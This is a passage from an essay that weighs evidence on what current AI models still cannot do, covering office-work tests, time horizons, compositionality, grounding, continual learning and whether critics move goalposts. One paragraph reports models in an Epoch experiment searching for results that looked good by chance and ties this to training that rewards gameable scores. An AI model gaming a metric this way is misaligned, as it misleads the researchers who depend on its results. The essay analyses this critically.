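Ordinary office work falls somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models met an average of 65% of the requirements on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models, including newer versions of those two, reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

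Time horizons also appear shorter in practice. Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those they could handle in Google's. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and someone has to work out what the task is before starting it.

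### What the remaining weaknesses have in common

If these weaknesses came from a failure of composition, models should struggle to combine skills they have separately, and improve when somebody divides the work for them. Such a failure may explain some of the trouble with long tasks, but Epoch's follow-up experiment suggests another cause. Newer models had apparently memorized the human paper, so they no longer needed to invent anything. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A researcher in that position has to decide whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug, which seems to require judgement and persistence more than the ability to combine known parts.

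The claim about compositionality would be impossible to refute if research were treated as only the combination of known ideas and skills, because every difficult task combines something and any failure at research would then count as a failure of composition.

A lack of grounding doesn't explain Epoch's results well either, at least if grounding means contact with the thing one is working on. The models ran real experiments and received real measurements, then searched for results that were good by chance. The results still relate to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory that a model's internal states get their functions from what training rewards. Training that rewards high scores may produce states that track how to get a high score, even when that differs from finding a better method. If so, adding a camera wouldn't fix the problem, which would require rewards that are harder to game.

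Difficulty learning on the job is another plausible explanation. A new employee at Epoch makes mistakes for a few weeks and then learns what her colleagues want. A deployed language model normally has fixed weights, so it must rely on its prompt and any notes it can keep. The Decoder reports that AAAI's panel identified weaknesses in continual learning, long-term planning and memory for particular events. None of these was Fodor and Pylyshyn's central complaint, though Harnad did stress learning by trial and error.

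This weakness may also be shrinking. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. But ten rounds of a game with fixed rules are much easier to learn from than a year of office work, which has no explicit score.

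The lack of automatic marking probably explains more than any of these, because it fits the otherwise odd fact that models can prove famous theorems but still design useless tests. A model can train on millions of mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, but there is no such check for whether a research project is worth a year's work. But nobody has yet isolated this cause. A good experiment would take a kind of task that models do badly, build a reliable way of marking it, and test whether training with those marks closes the gap.

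### Fair refinements and moved goalposts

Critics often respond to a new result by changing what they say AI cannot do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game", in which people promise to rethink everything if AI does a particular thing, then say afterwards that nobody doubted it would. He was describing people who dismiss AI in general, but the complaint also applies to some defences of grounding and symbols.

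It can also be reasonable to change a claim in response to evidence. The change is fair when the critic admits that the old claim failed, gives a reason for the new one that doesn't depend on knowing the result, and says what would count against it. Bender and Koller did well on one of these counts, because they set the limits of their claim before anyone could use them as an excuse. Marcus's prediction that image models will still make obvious compositional errors at the end of 2027 is also fair, because it has a date and could easily be wrong.

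Critics can fairly cite the system's use of a proof checker to argue that they were right only against someone who had denied that tools would help. If they cite it to defend the claim that networks can't combine parts, they are changing their claim after seeing the result, unless they had said in advance that tools were allowed and that a network without them would fail.

Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks so far looks like a fair refinement, because it has a plausible mechanism and they plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve. But it could easily become unfair. If METR's researchers find next year's test designs useful, someone could argue that designing tests was a verifiable task all along, because the researchers scored the designs.

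Optimists similarly tend to treat a high benchmark score as human-level ability and then explain away disappointing results at work. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. A critic who expects a barrier could do the same by specifying in advance the tasks, the date, the tools the system may use, and who will judge.
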